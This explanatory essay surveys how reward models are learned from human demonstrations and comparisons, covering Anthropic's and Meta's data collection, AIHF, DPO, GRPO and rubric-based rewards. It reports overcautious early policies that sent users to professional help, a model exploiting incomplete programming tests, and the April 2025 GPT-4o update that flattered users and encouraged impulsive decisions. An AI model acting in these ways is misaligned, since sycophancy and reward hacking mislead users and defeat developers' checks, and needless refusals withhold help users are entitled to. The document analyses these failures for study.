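Bai and colleagues tested whether the newer labels were better or just more numerous by training two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only the first collection, and the other used equal parts of all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This test is better controlled than the one in 2019. It shows that comparisons of better answers are more useful, but not how much of the benefit came from the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 stage.

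Better answers are also harder to rank. The final reward model predicted 74 per cent of the choices in the first collection, 70 per cent in the second and 67 per cent in the third.

Some problems came from the instructions to annotators, so more rounds of data collection under the same instructions would not have fixed them. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harm, they picked the *more* harmful reply, which made the rest of the conversation more harmful. The reward model learned what to avoid from this data, but the data contained few good responses to harmful requests. Early policies were too cautious and told users who expressed any displeasure to seek professional help. Crowdworkers also often preferred replies with broken web links, though they could have checked a link with a single click.

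Meta repeated the process on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the models of that name, lists 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons per demonstration. The team stopped collecting demonstrations after examining 180 of them and finding that the fine-tuned model's own answers were often as good. It then collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. Before training each new version, it collected comparisons of the latest version's answers to keep the reward model accurate.

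Meta's annotators also said how much better the chosen answer was, and the loss used this as a margin $m$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big).$$

If the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training keeps widening the gap on pairs where the difference was obvious. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model agreed with annotators on 81 per cent of the pairs they had called significantly different and on 55 per cent of the near-ties.

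The first few versions were trained to imitate answers selected by best-of-$n$ sampling, instead of with conventional reinforcement learning. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at rhyming. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely fixed this. The models improved over the rounds, but each version had both more comparisons and newer ones, so it's unclear whether the quantity or the recency of the comparisons mattered more.

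### One reward from both kinds of feedback

All of this work uses demonstrations and comparisons for separate purposes, although both show what people want. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, trained a single reward model on both. Their method, AIHF, searches for a reward that makes the annotators' comparisons probable under the Bradley-Terry model and the demonstrations probable under the policy that is best for that reward.

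Li and colleagues prove that the second part has a simple gradient, even though every change in the reward changes the best policy. Each update raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of an answer generated by the policy. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the two steps alternate.

Like LEOPARD, this method ranks the demonstrations above the policy's own answers throughout training. That ranking becomes wrong once the policy writes better than the demonstrators, and Meta's check of 180 demonstrations suggests that a language model can reach that point early.

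Li and colleagues argue that joint training works better than the usual pipeline when one kind of feedback is scarce. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 90 of 100 demonstrators write answer A, but three of the only four comparisons favour B. With $\beta = 1$, the usual pipeline multiplies the odds from the two sources. The demonstrations favour A by 9 to 1 and the comparisons favour B by 3 to 1, so the final policy writes A with odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent of the time. Joint training in effect pools the data, so A has 91 of the 104 choices and the policy writes it about 88 per cent of the time.

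Pooling the demonstrations and comparisons is better if demonstrators and annotators want the same thing and the four comparisons were misleading by chance. If the annotators were instead correcting a common fault in the demonstrations, pooling is worse, because 100 faulty examples outweigh four corrections. A designer can change the weights on the two kinds of feedback, but has to know which kind to trust.

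In experiments on models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, AIHF ended with higher average scores than the usual pipeline at every size. The scores came from a separate reward model. The demonstrations were 10,000 model-written answers that annotators had preferred in Anthropic's data. AIHF also did better on standard benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons.

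According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 supplied the comparisons in one of these datasets, and software generated the demonstrations in the other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about combining feedback from people, whose demonstrations and judgements go wrong in different ways.

Zeng and colleagues also report how often three kinds of reward gave the higher score to the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test. The chat figures in the first and third rows can be calculated from the averages.

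| Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of a policy trained directly on comparisons | 37% | 56% | 64% | 47% | 51% |
| Reward model, comparisons only | 95% | 57% | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| Reward model, comparisons and demonstrations | 94% | 55% | 64% | 77% | 73% |

Adding demonstrations helped with reasoning and made little difference elsewhere.

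### Doing without a reward model

The first row of the table comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It relies on an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

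$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The policy acts as its own reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, so training requires no second network and no newly generated answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted preference of 73 per cent means that the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Spread over 200 tokens, this is only about 5 per cent per token.

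The drawback is that DPO in this form learns only from answers already in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues expect a separate reward model to generalise better, because the policy can write new answers and have them scored, though this takes more memory and computing. Their experimental results are consistent with this. In one experiment, they used only demonstrations as data and treated them as preferred to the model's own answers. After two rounds, a method with a separate reward model had raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, which uses a loss like DPO's on such pairs, reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second.

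These results are a weak basis for choosing a method in general. They come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and DPO's implicit reward did worse than chance on chat and reasoning, which may reflect that training run or the way of scoring more than the method itself. DPO does not remove the risk of overoptimisation, since the same rise and fall in quality appeared in the earlier study of direct methods.

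### Preference rewards in late 2026

Baldo and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that rewards based on checks by a program are now the standard. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs tests. Models can be trained for much longer with these rewards than with preference models, and reinforcement learning now sometimes uses at least as much computing as pretraining. A model can still exploit an incomplete check, as happened with the two easy tests in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

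For open-ended tasks, some developers have replaced the reward model with a separate language model that scores each answer against a written rubric. A rubric is easy to inspect and change, but it covers only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly even when they rated answers with a shared rubric. They argue that preference rewards remain valuable for work such as counselling and fiction, where people can recognise quality more easily than they can say what it consists of. They designed their own method to repair preference rewards, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the difficulty of specifying quality was also the original reason for learning a reward.

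In other cases, the reward is still learned from comparisons, but a model makes them instead of a person. UltraFeedback, the source of the comparisons in the Mistral experiment, has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all judged by GPT-4. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, wanted fresh labels throughout training but considered human ones infeasible for open-source teams with small budgets. They trained a preference model on existing public data and used it in place of human annotators. These labels are cheap, but they can correct only the mistakes that the preference model can detect.

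The learning algorithm has also changed. GRPO, which Baldo and colleagues describe as a standard component, samples a group of answers to each prompt from the policy and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 become 1, 0, 0 and −1. Adding 10 to all four original rewards would give the same results, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt has no effect here.

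Developers can also combine several kinds of reward. In a 2025 account of an update that had gone wrong, OpenAI described combining signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written guidelines and popular with users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

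OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

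A small change in weights can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1.5. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher, 2 to 1.75. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.2 to 2, and training then makes flattery more likely wherever the same trade-off arises. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

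A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is also judging a single answer rather than comparing two. The answer is often about the user's own life, and the user may never see a more candid alternative. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment in which Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and the corresponding author of the InstructGPT paper, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

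#### Why testing missed it

The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had not asked the expert testers who chatted with the model to look for it either. Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

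The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had just become part of the reward. A model that has learned to please users in the moment will do well on their immediate ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that evaluating a model with the same group of people who trained it is risky, because the model may have learned the quirks of their judgement.

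OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good.

#### What a developer's report can establish

Reports like these cover what experiments with annotators leave out, because the users had their own problems, came back day after day, and were far more numerous than the participants in any study. The episode shows that a reward can pass a developer's tests and still favour behaviour that the developer's guidelines discourage. Once the model was in wide use, people inside and outside the company were able to recognise the fault within days.

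The cause is harder to establish. Restoring the old version removed every change in the update, so the recovery is evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but not that the thumbs signal did. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It also says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but in its second it says that this update added the reward based on that data. Both may be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way.

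Outsiders cannot check any of this without the training data, the weight on each reward and the earlier versions of the model, which a company has reasons to keep private. Even OpenAI would need an expensive experiment to be sure. Because the three changes may interact, it would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Neither account describes retraining the model with only the thumbs signal removed.
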